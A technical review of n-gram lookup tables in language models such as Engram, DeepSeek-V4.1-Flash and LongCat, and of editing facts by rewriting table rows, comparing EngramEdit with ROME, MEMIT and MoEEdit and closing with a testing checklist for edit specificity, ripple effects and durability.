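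The other, more serious reason is that the table may mainly identify names. Suppose the body uses the rows for "Ada Brandt" to identify the person, and a later feed-forward layer supplies "Siemens". Switching off the table would then remove the answer even though the fact is stored in the body. Reading comprehension would still work because it doesn't need the stored fact. The early attention peak in Qwen2.5-7B is ambiguous in the same way.

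Comparison with the other models suggests that the table does more than add capacity. A small model without experts or a table, which also uses 3.8 billion parameters per token, scored 33.0% on TriviaQA, twice the score of the Engram model with its table switched off. The model with experts but no table scored 48.8%. A body can therefore learn to recall many of these facts without a table, and the Engram model's body seems to have relied on the table for some of them. This would explain why adding the table raised the TriviaQA score by just 1.9 points, while removing it afterwards lowered the score by about 36.

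In the nearest test on another design, Sadhukhan and colleagues replaced STEM's rows for "Spain" with those for "Germany", and the model gave Berlin as the capital. This can't settle the question either, because the body could read "Germany" from the rows and supply Berlin itself.

Two further experiments would help to separate storage from identification:

- A researcher could train a probe to predict people's employers from their Engram rows alone. Success on people outside the probe's training set would show that the rows contain this information before the body has done anything.
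- A researcher could switch the table off and briefly train the body on text that doesn't mention the tested facts. If the answers returned quickly, the body must have held them.

### Lookup tables in released models

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the largest of these models, with 552 billion parameters in the body and 196 billion in Engram tables. The tables feed into the second and fifteenth of the model's 40 layers. DeepSeek made only two changes to the original design. It dropped the mixing with earlier positions, because the small gain didn't justify the added complexity, and trained the tables with a method that needs less memory.

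It also added runs of four tokens. In the earlier experiments, these had slightly hurt results with a table of 1.6 billion parameters, but Cheng and colleagues had suggested they might help in larger tables. For each of the three lengths, eight hash functions each select a row of 256 numbers from their own table of about 16 million rows. This gives 3 × 8 × 16 million × 256, or about 98 billion parameters, at each of the two layers.

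Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is smaller, with 125 billion parameters in the body and another 51 billion in n-gram tables that feed into layer 2. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) used a compressed copy of the model to solve visual puzzles. The copy takes up 115 GiB, of which 47.7 GiB is the n-gram tables, stored at one byte per parameter. The tables stay in main memory, so the AI processors have to hold less than 70 GiB.

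The shares in the table below are rough calculations from the published sizes, using the same definition of inactive parameters as the allocation experiment.

| Model | N-gram tables | Other parameters | Used per token | Tables' share of inactive parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engram test model | 5.7 billion | 21.0 billion | 3.8 billion | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196 billion | 552 billion | 8 or 16 billion | 27% |
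| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 billion | 125 billion | 6 billion | 30% |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 31.4 billion | 37.1 billion | 2.9 to 4.5 billion | 48 to 49% |

DeepSeek's and Qwen's shares are close to the best one found in the allocation experiment. LongCat's share is about twice as high, in line with its developers' advice to give input embeddings as many parameters as the rest of the model. That advice doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment, because the designs combine the table rows with the transformer body in different ways.

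DeepSeek and Qwen report that their new models match or nearly match much larger predecessors. Both also changed attention, the connections between layers and the training method, so these overall results don't show how much the tables contributed.

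## Editing a fact by rewriting table rows

An engineer might want to change Ada Brandt's employer from Siemens to Bosch in a model with n-gram tables, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The engineer can work out in advance which rows the model reads at the end of her name, and rewrite them without changing the transformer body. Established editing methods change the body's feed-forward weights, so a table edit is worthwhile only if it improves on them.

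### How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the body

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME together with causal tracing in 2022, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit build on it. All three treat the second matrix of a feed-forward layer, W, as an associative memory and change what it returns for a name. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, describe the common procedure. For Ada Brandt it works like this:

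1. Choose a layer and run the model on "Ada Brandt works for". At "t", the last token of the name, record the vector k that enters W. The layer's output there is v = Wk.
2. Add a vector δ to this output and adjust δ, with all weights frozen, until the model predicts "Bosch". A penalty keeps the prediction after "Ada Brandt is a" close to the original one, so that the rest of her description survives.
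3. Remove δ and change W so that the layer itself produces v* = v + δ when it receives k.

The methods differ mainly in the third step. ROME makes one edit at a time and meets the target exactly. It uses a sample of input vectors k₀ from ordinary text and adds up the matrices k₀k₀ᵀ to get C. The change to W is then

ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Multiplying ΔW by k gives v* − Wk, so the edited matrix maps k to v*. For any other input vector k′, the output shifts by the same vector times (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. If this fraction is 0.3 for Jonas Weber, the output for his vector shifts by 30% of the change that moves Ada Brandt to Bosch. Of all the updates that map k to v*, ROME's changes the outputs for the sampled vectors least, but it can't reduce every such fraction to zero.

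MEMIT makes many edits at once and accepts a compromise. If the columns of K are the input vectors for all the edits, and the columns of R are the missing parts of their outputs, the change is

ΔW = RKᵀ(KKᵀ + C)⁻¹,

where C now includes a weight that sets how strongly the method protects ordinary text. AlphaEdit protects it more strictly, by projecting the change onto directions that have no effect on the sampled vectors. Vectors outside the sample can still shift, which may be why AlphaEdit lost specificity in the one-layer model of Garcia and colleagues.

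All these edits depend on how similar an input vector is to k. Text after the name can't change the vector at "t", so "Ada Brandt works for" and "Ada Brandt's employer is" trigger the edit equally. Different words before the name change the vector somewhat and usually weaken the edit. In a table, by contrast, a run of tokens either selects a row or doesn't, so a row edit is easier to confine, but a rewording is also more likely to miss it.

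### Swapping the rows for Spain and Germany

The simplest row edit is to copy one token's rows over another's. STEM gives each token one long row in each of several layers, and Sadhukhan and colleagues replaced the rows for "Spain" with those for "Germany" in all of these layers. After the prompt "The capital of Spain is", the edited model's most likely next tokens closely matched those the original model gave for Germany, with "Berlin" ahead of "Madrid". Given "Country: Spain. Capital:", the edited model wrote a paragraph about Berlin. The swap changed the answer even though the ordinary input row for "Spain" and all the shared weights stayed the same.

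The swap is straightforward when both names have the same number of tokens. For other cases the team tried four ways of filling the positions of the original name:

| Method | When it applies | Rows at the original name's positions |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | The original name is longer | Rows for a special padding token, followed by those for the new name |
| Copying | The original name is longer | Repeated rows; a new name with tokens A and B fills five positions as A, A, B, B, B |
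| Selection | The original name is shorter | Rows for the new name's most informative tokens, leaving out words such as "of" |
| Averaging | Always | The average of the new name's rows, at every position |

Padding on the left worked slightly better than padding on the right. With padding or copying, replacing "United States of America" with "Czech Republic" made the model describe Prague. With selection, replacing it with "United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland" produced a paragraph about London. Replacing "United States" with "California" produced Sacramento. Averaging was stable over many examples, even though it discards the order of the tokens.

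When a name has several tokens, the program has to make the swap only where the name appears. If an engineer permanently overwrote the rows for "United", "States", "of" and "America", the change to "of" would affect nearly every English text.

The swap also replaces the whole entity, but an engineer usually wants to change only one fact about it. A model given Germany's rows for "Spain" should also answer questions about Spain's language, rivers and neighbours as if they were about Germany. Similarly, giving Ada Brandt the rows of a Bosch employee would also give her that person's age and home town. Changing only her employer would require row values that no existing entity has, and Sadhukhan and colleagues don't try to train any.

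The paper describes the edits as having "high reliability and low collateral change", but its January 2026 version supports this only with worked examples. It gives no success rate or tests on unrelated prompts. The appendix covers reasoning, long texts and variants of the design, but not editing. The examples do show that a few rows can determine which country the model writes about.

### Writing personal facts into Engram rows

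Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, trains new row values instead of copying old ones. The aim is to let an assistant remember facts about its user, such as a doctor's name or an allergy. Engram, the design with hashed rows for runs of two and three tokens, had no public trained models, so Li trained four small ones with 178 million to 1.22 billion parameters. If a user's favourite spice is saffron, the method works as follows:

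1. Take the prompt "My favourite spice is" and find the runs of two and three tokens at its end, "spice is" and "favourite spice is".
2. Apply the eight hash functions for each length. This gives 16 rows.
3. Adjust these rows until the model continues the prompt with "saffron", and leave everything else frozen.

When a user has many facts, accuracy depends heavily on how the third step is done. In one of the smaller models, with 100 facts per user, calculating the row values directly with a formula gave the correct first token of the answer for 6% of facts. Training each fact separately for fifteen steps raised this to 38%, and training all of the user's rows together raised it to 68%.

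Engram calculates its gate partly from the rows, so the new values also control whether the model uses them. Training raised the gate at the end of the prompt from about 0.02, which is nearly closed, to 0.99. In a test with 16 facts, no position except the end of the prompt changed in any layer.

The edits worked only in the later of the model's two Engram layers. In the 1.22-billion-parameter model, recall was 100% when Li wrote the facts at layer 11, but 25% at layer 2 with the same amount of training. The row pushes the model directly towards its next token, and after layer 2 there are many layers that can undo that push. This is awkward for released models such as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which feeds its tables only into layer 2.

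### How much unrelated text changes

To measure side effects, Li made separate edits for 20 invented users of the 1.22-billion-parameter model and calculated the loss, in bits per byte, on 262,000 tokens of unrelated text. Editing the Engram rows raised the loss by an average of 0.00005. A separate LoRA for each user, applied to the attention matrices, raised it by 1.784, from about 0.73.

The figure for the rows is easy to believe, because the model uses a changed row only when a run of tokens selects it. The figure for LoRA depends more on the set-up. Li trained each LoRA for 1,500 steps per fact, and a shorter run, or one that mixed in ordinary text, would probably have done less damage. On four instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, LoRAs trained for individual users with a different recipe even improved answers to indirect questions on average. The measured ratio of over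 30,000 between the two methods is therefore a poor guide to how a carefully trained LoRA would compare.

With rows alone, the model correctly answered only 23% of indirect questions, such as where a user should go for a heart check-up. Li therefore added a LoRA shared by all users, meant to teach the model to reason with personal facts without storing those of the 20 test users. Its training examples came from ten other users, and each example listed the facts needed for a question, followed by the question and its answer. With the shared LoRA and a user's own rows, the model correctly answered 44% of indirect questions, compared with 6% for a separate LoRA per user.

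The shared LoRA raises the loss on unrelated text by 0.386 bits per byte, about half of the original loss. The rewritten rows add almost nothing to this increase. An engineer who only needs direct recall can leave the LoRA out.

The paper is a preprint whose only author, Li, works at the company Pine AI. All the row edits are in small models that Li trained. The code and models are public, so other researchers can check the results.

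### What happens when rows collide

If two users store an answer to "My favourite spice is", their facts need the same 16 rows, and the later fact overwrites the earlier one. Li avoids this by keeping each user's rows outside the table. The program copies them in before it answers that user and restores the original rows afterwards. The rows for 100 facts take up 88 kilobytes, compared with 14.2 megabytes for a LoRA.

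A chance collision between different runs usually affects only one or two of the 16 rows, so an unrelated text gets a weak version of the change. In a simulation with 100 invented users, the rows for words that distinguish users, such as surnames and cities, overlapped by 4.5% between pairs of users.

A more serious limit is that training adjusts the rows to work together. At least 98% of 1,000 facts were right when each had private rows, but only 35% were right when one user's 1,000 facts were all in use at once. The table was still more than 99% empty, so Li attributes the drop to interference between facts during training.

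The exact match also limits generalisation. A question that ends in different tokens selects different rows, so the engineer has to write the fact once for every expected wording. Recall was 96.9% when this was done for 16 facts with four rewordings of each, but that mostly measures how well the method stores wordings it was given. Two facts don't combine either. A model that has stored "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex" should be able to say where the user's doctor works. On 63 such pairs, the model recalled 99.2% of the single facts. It answered 90.6% of the combined questions that ended in the same words as the second fact, and 12.9% of the others.

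For facts about other people, writing the answer into the rows for the end of the prompt causes a further problem. "Ada Brandt works for" and "Jonas Weber works for" end in the same two tokens, so the model reads the same eight rows for that pair in both prompts. An edit that makes it answer "Bosch" for Ada Brandt would probably push it toward that answer for Jonas Weber too. A fact about Ada Brandt is better stored in the rows at the end of her name.

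### EngramEdit's three steps

Cai and colleagues edit the table rows looked up at the end of the name. They use LongCat-Flash-Lite, which averages each token's embedding with twelve table vectors, four each for runs of two, three and four tokens. The averaging happens before the first layer, so every layer of the body can still combine the result with the question.

At the "t" of "Ada Brandt", the model reads rows for "Brand t", for "Ada Brand t" and for the four-token run that also includes the token before her name. The rows read there for "The employer of Ada Brandt is" and "The company that employs Ada Brandt is" therefore differ only in the four-token run. A one-token name such as "Rome" is harder to edit, because "of Rome" and "in Rome" have no runs in common and an edit written for one misses the other.

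The first step finds a target. The model writes four rewordings of the original prompt, with instructions to vary the words just before the name. The editor then adds one vector, δ, to the averaged vector at the end of the name in all five wordings, and adjusts δ until the model gives the new answer. This follows ROME, including the penalty on changes after "Ada Brandt is a", except that the editor adds δ before the body instead of inside it.

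In the second step, the editor lists which runs of tokens each wording uses. The list forms a matrix A with one row per wording and one column per run. An entry is 1 if the wording uses the run and 0 if it doesn't. A run that occurs in several wordings, or in edits of several facts, gets a single column.

The third step divides the wanted changes among the runs. If B contains the target change for each wording and U the update for each run, the editor minimises

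‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖².

The first part measures how far the edits miss their targets. The second charges for large updates, with a higher penalty λⱼ for runs that other texts are likely to contain. The solution is

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB,

where Λ has the penalties on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

### A worked update

Suppose there are two wordings, each of which uses one run of its own and one run that they share. The penalty is 0.1 for each wording's own run and 1 for the shared one. To keep the example short, the updates are single numbers: u₁ and u₂ for the own runs, and s for the shared run. The targets are b₁ and b₂. The matrix A has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the best updates satisfy three equations:

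- 1.1u₁ + s = b₁
- 1.1u₂ + s = b₂
- u₁ + u₂ + 3s = b₁ + b₂

| Targets | First wording's own run | Second wording's own run | Shared run | Change reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.154 | 0.923 and 0.923 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.909 | −0.909 | 0 | 0.909 and −0.909 |

Two wordings of the same fact have equal targets because they share δ. Most of the change then goes to each wording's own runs, since changing the shared run is penalized ten times as heavily. Two different facts that share a run can have opposite targets, in which case the editor leaves the shared run alone. If the two facts had no runs of their own, the editor couldn't meet both targets.

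The penalties in the experiments have a similar range. Each penalty depends on the length of the token run and how often the run occurs in up to three million Wikipedia articles. Under the published settings, the penalty is 0.06 for a four-token run that never occurs in those articles and 0.86 for the most common pair of tokens.

Cai and colleagues store the updates separately from the hashed tables. Each stored vector is keyed by an exact run of tokens, and the model adds it whenever that run appears. This removes chance collisions, so an update can affect only texts that contain its run. After 2,000 edits, the store held 9,253 vectors. At the model's width of 3,072, that is about 28 million numbers, less than a thousandth as many as in the n-gram tables.

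It also means the original tables may not be essential. An engineer could attach the same kind of store to an ordinary model and add its vectors to the token embeddings. The edits might work less well because the body of such a model wasn't trained to use information about whole names at that point. Testing this would show how much EngramEdit's performance depends on the original tables.

### Results after 2,000 edits

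CounterFact, the main benchmark, replaces true facts with false ones, for example by changing the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Efficacy and generalisation use the lenient test, which only compares the new answer with the old one. Specificity is the share of prompts about other people or things, such as Montesquieu's native language, where the right answer remains more probable than the edit's new answer. ZsRE uses questions with real answers and counts how many of the answer's tokens the model predicts correctly when given the preceding tokens. Its specificity score is the model's accuracy on unrelated questions.

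MoEEdit adapts the approach of MEMIT and AlphaEdit to mixture-of-experts models. It is the strongest on CounterFact of the rival methods that change the transformer body. "Direct training" uses ordinary gradient descent to adjust the vectors for the token runs at the end of the name, without the joint solution.

| Method | CounterFact efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | ZsRE efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
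|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 44.4 |
| MoEEdit with rewordings | 80.7 | 59.8 | 66.0 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 42.8 |
| Direct training | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| Direct training with rewordings | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 | 67.2 | 64.2 | 37.7 |
| EngramEdit without rewordings | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 | 95.1 | 83.4 | 38.5 |
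| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

On CounterFact, EngramEdit has much better generalisation and specificity than MoEEdit, though training the same vectors directly gives equally high specificity. Much of the generalisation comes from the rewordings, which also helped direct training a great deal. When both methods use the same rewordings, EngramEdit leads direct training by about six points on CounterFact but almost 30 on ZsRE.

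The specificity results on ZsRE favor MoEEdit instead. It answered more unrelated questions correctly than the unedited model did, while EngramEdit answered fewer. Cai and colleagues explain that MoEEdit's score includes newly correct answers. By their count, MoEEdit corrected 5.1% of the unrelated answers and made 2.3% wrong that had been right, while EngramEdit corrected 0.9% and made 5.3% wrong. The newly correct answers inflate MoEEdit's score, but it also spoiled fewer answers, so editing the tables was not the safer method on this test.

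Part of the reason is that names share short runs of tokens with other texts. After the CounterFact edits, the model failed 3.2% of the prompts about other subjects that it had previously answered correctly, a total of 567 errors. About 80% of these errors occurred in prompts that used runs updated only for facts other than the one being tested. Another 44 occurred in prompts that used no updated runs, which should be impossible. The team suspects that small rounding differences between two executions of the model caused these 44 errors.

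### Questions that need several facts

MQuAKE tests whether a model can reason with its new facts. In one case, the edits make the football coach Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the United Kingdom's head of state. The model must then name the head of state of the country where Santos is a citizen. Each of the test's 3,000 cases requires two to four facts.

EngramEdit and ordinary fine-tuning of the experts both got about 6% right when the model had to answer immediately. When the model could reason in writing first, EngramEdit got about 25% right, and fine-tuning, the next-best method, got about 8.5%. The table shows the results with written reasoning.

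| Facts needed | EngramEdit | Fine-tuning | MoEEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 36.9% | 12.6% | 0.6% |
| Three | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| Four | 15.1% | 9.7% | 0.3% |

Writing out the intermediate answer helps because the model can only use an update if it reads the right sequence of tokens. The question mentions Santos but not the United Kingdom, so the model can't use the second update until it has written "United Kingdom" and read it back. Li's test of combined facts shows the same limit, but there the model had no chance to write the intermediate answer.

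A 25% success rate is still low, and the scoring is generous, because a case counts as right if the model answers any one of several versions of the question correctly. The model can use the edited facts in reasoning, but far less reliably than one might expect from the 97% for reworded single facts.

### Five thousand edits

Cai and colleagues extended both main tests to 5,000 edits, and EngramEdit still generalised best. On CounterFact, only 49 of the 5,000 edits failed on their own prompts. Of these failures, 48 were among the 433 facts that shared an updated run with another edited fact. About 11% of that group therefore failed, compared with one of the other 4,567 facts. Conflicts between edits were rare but caused nearly all the failures, and they should become more common as the number of edits grows.

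The model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tests of language and knowledge. The largest decline was on MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The two sentences can contain different runs of tokens, so an update may affect only one of them. Each test had only 100 examples, so small changes on any one test mean little.

### Which parts of the method matter

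The method works much better when it solves for all wordings together. When the team solved for each wording separately, generalisation on CounterFact fell from 97.0% to 72.8%, and efficacy on ZsRE fell from 97.3% to 57.4%. Two rewordings worked nearly as well as four, and more than four added little. The penalty on common runs made only a small difference, as removing it lowered specificity on CounterFact from 85.2% to 84.7%.

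The choice of runs had a larger effect:

| Runs that the editor may change | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 98.3 | 96.4 | 84.5 |
| Three tokens | 90.3 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| Four tokens | 68.9 | 57.8 | 87.4 |
| Two, three and four tokens | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| One to four tokens | 99.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |

Longer runs of tokens are more specific but easier to miss. Adding single tokens lowered specificity by over ten points and brought no benefit. This result directly measures what an engineer gains by using rows for whole names instead of the ordinary one-token rows.

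Rewordings that use none of the fact's updated runs made up about 2% of the test wordings but half of all generalisation failures. "Ms Brandt" could still use the update because it shares the run "Brand t" with "Ada Brandt", although the update would also affect any other person called Brandt. A question about "the head of the turbine team" that never mentions her name would not use the update.

### Comparisons that are still missing

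The experiments leave out ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. Cai and colleagues explain that AlphaEdit's formula is for a single feed-forward matrix, and that applying it to a model with many experts would require deciding which experts to change. MoEEdit is a reasonable substitute, but comparing against it doesn't establish how a table edit in LongCat compares with AlphaEdit in an ordinary model of similar quality. All the methods that edit the body changed layer 7. Hase and colleagues found that the choice of layer greatly affects editing, so some of these methods might have done better at another layer.

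More importantly, the comparison includes no method that supplies the new fact from outside the model's weights. For a few facts, the obvious alternative is to put "Ada Brandt works for Bosch" in the prompt. The closest comparisons would be editors such as WISE and NeuralDB, which, much like EngramEdit, add a separate memory and leave the original weights unchanged.

All the results come from one model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, which averages its table vectors. DeepSeek's and Qwen's models have a gate that depends on the rows, so updating a row changes both the information and how much the model uses it. Cai and colleagues derive a version of the third step for gated models, using either gradient descent or a linear approximation, but they don't test it. Li's edits show that training can open such a gate in small models.

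### Removing a fact

An engineer may want the model to forget Ada Brandt's employer without learning a new one, perhaps because she has asked for it to be deleted. This is easy if the fact exists only in rows that someone added. In Li's system, deleting a user's rows removes everything that user stored, because the shared weights never contained it. This doesn't hold for the ten users whose facts were used to train the shared LoRA.

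Facts learned in pretraining are harder to edit. Cai and colleagues switched off the updates for each edited fact, which averaged fewer than five vectors. Of the 5,850 prompts on which the edits had worked, 5,228 failed again, and on average the model preferred the original answer. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen updates had no effect on any prompt. An edit can therefore be undone cleanly, but this also shows that the old fact was still in the model and the edit only overrode it.

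Clearing the original rows for "Ada Brandt" would go further, but it would work only if those rows hold the fact or the body can't recognise her without them. With the whole table switched off, the large Engram model of Cheng and colleagues lost most of its accuracy on factual questions, but one of Li's much smaller models kept 93.3% of its factual recall, so clearing a few rows there would remove very little. In hashed tables, other runs of tokens also use the cleared rows, and a different spelling of the name would lead to different rows.

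Other changes on the embedding side have similar drawbacks. Adding noise to the embeddings of her name, as in causal tracing, would suppress her employer along with every other fact about her stored in the model. Lowering the output row for "Siemens" would affect every text about the company. An editor such as EngramEdit could instead aim for an answer like "unknown" and leave other facts about her alone, but the old fact would remain in the model, as it does after an ordinary edit.

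The experiments with STEM, User as Engram and EngramEdit don't include removing a pretrained fact, so they provide no direct evidence that clearing or retraining rows would remove one. An engineer handling a deletion request shouldn't rely on a row edit unless further tests show that the old answer can't be recovered.

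## Checking that an edit is complete and confined

Before deciding whether to accept an edit, a tester should run every test prompt on the original model and save its answers. Without those answers, the tester can't tell whether the edit caused an error. If the edited model gets Jonas Weber's birthplace wrong, for example, the original may have got it wrong too. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity are averages over many edits, but the tester has to decide about a single edit or batch.

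The table below uses Ada Brandt's move from Siemens to Bosch. The cheapest tests come first.

| Test | What to run | What a pass looks like | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed parameters | A comparison with a trusted copy of the model | Only the approved rows or weights differ | An unrecorded change |
| Rewordings | About 20 wordings that the editor didn't use | The model writes "Bosch" in nearly all of them | The edit works only in certain wordings |
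| Other names | "Dr Brandt", "A. Brandt", a former surname | The model still writes "Bosch" | The edit depends on one spelling |
| Reverse question | A question whose answer is now Ada Brandt | The model names her | The edit works in one direction only |
| Consequences | Questions that depend on her employer, and others about her that don't | Answers of the first kind change and the others stay the same | An isolated fact, or damage to other facts about her |
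| Shared tokens | Prompts about other things that contain the edited tokens | The same answers as before | Spillover |
| Other token splits | The edited prompts, split into different tokens | "Siemens" doesn't return | The old fact is still within reach |
| General ability | Tests of knowledge, reasoning and writing | No drop larger than the margin of error | Broad damage |
| Later fine-tuning | The planned fine-tuning, then the first tests again | Edited facts survive as often as untouched ones | A fragile edit |

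An edit can fail some checks and still be acceptable. An assistant that only answers questions about named employees doesn't need to answer the reverse question, but spillover is a problem for every user.

### Rewordings, other names and the reverse question

The model should write its answer to each rewording in full. A test that only compares "Bosch" with "Siemens" would pass a model that answers "Munich".

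The tester can predict some failures of a table edit by checking whether each rewording contains a run of tokens with an updated vector. In the CounterFact experiment by Cai and colleagues, the edit succeeded on 97 to 99% of the rewordings that contained such a run for the right fact.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits carry over to other names for the subject, such as from the musician Prince to "Prince Roger Nelson". Accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. But the editing methods it tested change the transformer body, which may already link both names to the same person. If Ada Brandt used to be called Ada Keller, the old name shares none of the updated runs, and a table edit would miss it. Table edits therefore need a separate test with other names for the subject.

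Models that learn "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a failure known as the reversal curse. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) finds that most editing methods have serious deficiencies on these reversed questions. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the problem persists even in models that can fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text.

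A fair reverse test needs a fact that identifies one person. Working at Bosch doesn't, because Bosch has many employees. Suppose instead that an edit makes Ada Brandt head of Bosch's turbine team. The model should then complete "The head of Bosch's turbine team is" with her name. If the update applies only at the end of her name, the edit cannot affect this answer, because the model doesn't read the changed row until after it has written the name. The engineer would have to store a second edit under the words for the job.

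### Consequences of the fact

Cohen and colleagues use the term "ripple effects" for the other facts that an edit should change. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of question. The examples here are adapted to Ada Brandt and her invented husband, Tom Lang.

| Kind of question | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | Whether she and Jonas Weber are colleagues | Changes to "no" |
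| Facts about the new answer | Where her employer has its headquarters | Changes from Munich to Gerlingen |
| Facts that lead to the subject | Where Tom Lang's wife works | Changes to Bosch |
| Other names for the subject | Where Dr Brandt works | Changes to Bosch |
| Other answers to the same question | Which languages she speaks, after an edit that adds French | Still includes German |
| Other facts about the subject | Where she was born | Stays the same |

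The team counted a question only if the edit itself had worked and the model could output the necessary facts beforehand. This rule is useful for any tester because a model that can't output the location of Bosch's headquarters can't answer the second question correctly.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 XL, averaged over recent, random and popular facts. The editor MEND trains a second network to turn ordinary gradients into local changes.

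| Kind of question | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical rules | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Facts about the new answer | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Facts that lead to the subject | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other facts about the subject | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The most worrying result is in the last row, where all three editors spoiled about 60% or more of the answers that the original model had gotten right and the edits should have left alone. The usual specificity tests miss this damage because their questions are about other subjects. Tests of table edits have the same gap. A vector stored under "Ada Brandt" is active in every question about her, including where she was born, but EngramEdit's specificity score on CounterFact covers only other people and things.

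Checking that "Siemens" has disappeared isn't enough either. When Cohen and colleagues inspected samples of 200 failures, the model had kept the old answer in at most 32% of each sample. In the rest, it avoided answering or gave a different wrong answer.

Facts about well-known subjects can be harder to edit consistently. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical rules was 53.8% for random facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects. This may be because more facts depend on a fact about a popular subject. A good benchmark average is therefore weak evidence that an edit about a famous person is consistent.

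These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical generalisation as the most challenging kind of ripple effect. In the 2023 tests, simply putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by over 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA, and an edit that handles consequences worse than a prompt does may not be worth making.

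### Unrelated prompts that share tokens

For a table edit, the list of updated runs also shows where to look for spillover. The tester can search a large text collection for sentences containing these runs and compare the model's answers before and after the edit. If the update for Ada Brandt includes the run "Brand t", questions about the former German chancellor Willy Brandt are an obvious test.

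The tester can check the software with prompts that contain no updated run of tokens. The model's outputs on these prompts should be identical before and after the edit, apart from rounding, so a larger difference means something else has changed. In the experiment by Cai and colleagues, the model lost only 0.28% of its correct answers to such prompts. If the input and output embeddings are tied, the tester must also check whether the model now writes the edited token more often, even on prompts that don't contain it.

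There is no list of the inputs that an edit to the body affects. The best substitute is a sample of close neighbours. For an edit about an engineer at Siemens, these would include other engineers and other Siemens employees.

### When a specificity score misleads

Some benchmarks measure specificity as the percentage of unrelated questions that the edited model answers correctly. This percentage can rise while the edit does damage, because

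score after − score before = share newly right − share newly wrong.

If an edit makes 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and happens to correct 60 others, accuracy rises by one percentage point even though 110 answers have changed.

Cai and colleagues separated these changes on ZsRE, where the unedited model answered about 41.5% of the unrelated questions correctly. The last column is calculated from their figures. UnKE is an editor that adjusts a whole layer, and FT-L is fine-tuning with a limit on how much each parameter can change.

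| Editor | Newly right | Newly wrong | Change in score | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 11.3% | 3.0% | +8.3 | 7% |
| MoEEdit | 5.1% | 2.3% | +2.8 | 6% |
| FT-L | 4.8% | 0.6% | +4.2 | 1% |
| EngramEdit | 0.9% | 5.3% | −4.3 | 13% |

UnKE has the best score, but it also switched the most answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about 14% of them. Its gains may be partly due to the 2,000 edits being in question form, which could also have taught the model how to answer such questions. That improvement may be welcome, but it wouldn't count as specificity because it extends beyond the edited facts.

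A tester should therefore report gains and losses separately and base the decision on the losses. This still misses cases where one wrong answer replaces another, so it's worth comparing the answers themselves too.

### General ability

Gains and losses can also cancel out across whole tests. After thousands of edits with UnKE or ordinary fine-tuning, models were much better at judging the sentiment of film reviews and much worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another. An average over several tests can hide this, so each test needs its own limit.

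When accuracy is near 50%, a test with 100 questions has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and a test with 2,000 questions has a margin of about 2. At least one test should make the model write at length, because Smith and colleagues saw a model's programming score collapse while its multiple-choice score stayed the same.

### Whether the edit survives fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model again after editing it. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how this affects 50 edited facts, using 100 unedited facts for comparison. The original model could recall all 150 with some confidence.

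They edited the facts with ROME, MEMIT, single-layer fine-tuning, and MALMEN, which uses a second network to calculate the weight changes. All the edits worked at first. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on four kinds of data: web text, factual statements, film reviews and instructions. They removed texts containing key words from the tested facts so that the new data couldn't contradict the edits.

Edited facts generally survived fine-tuning less well than untouched ones. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT survived least often on three of the four kinds of fine-tuning data, but ROME's survived most often on factual statements, which had the same form as the edits. A test of whether an edit lasts should therefore use the data planned for the real fine-tuning.

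For Llama 3 8B, they tested only fine-tuning on instructions, with 100,000 examples:

| Editor | Edited facts kept | Untouched facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN's edits lost 18.5 points during fine-tuning, while the untouched pretrained facts lost hardly any. The edits look as durable as those facts because the two columns have different starting points. Editing had already reduced the untouched facts from 100% to about 80%.

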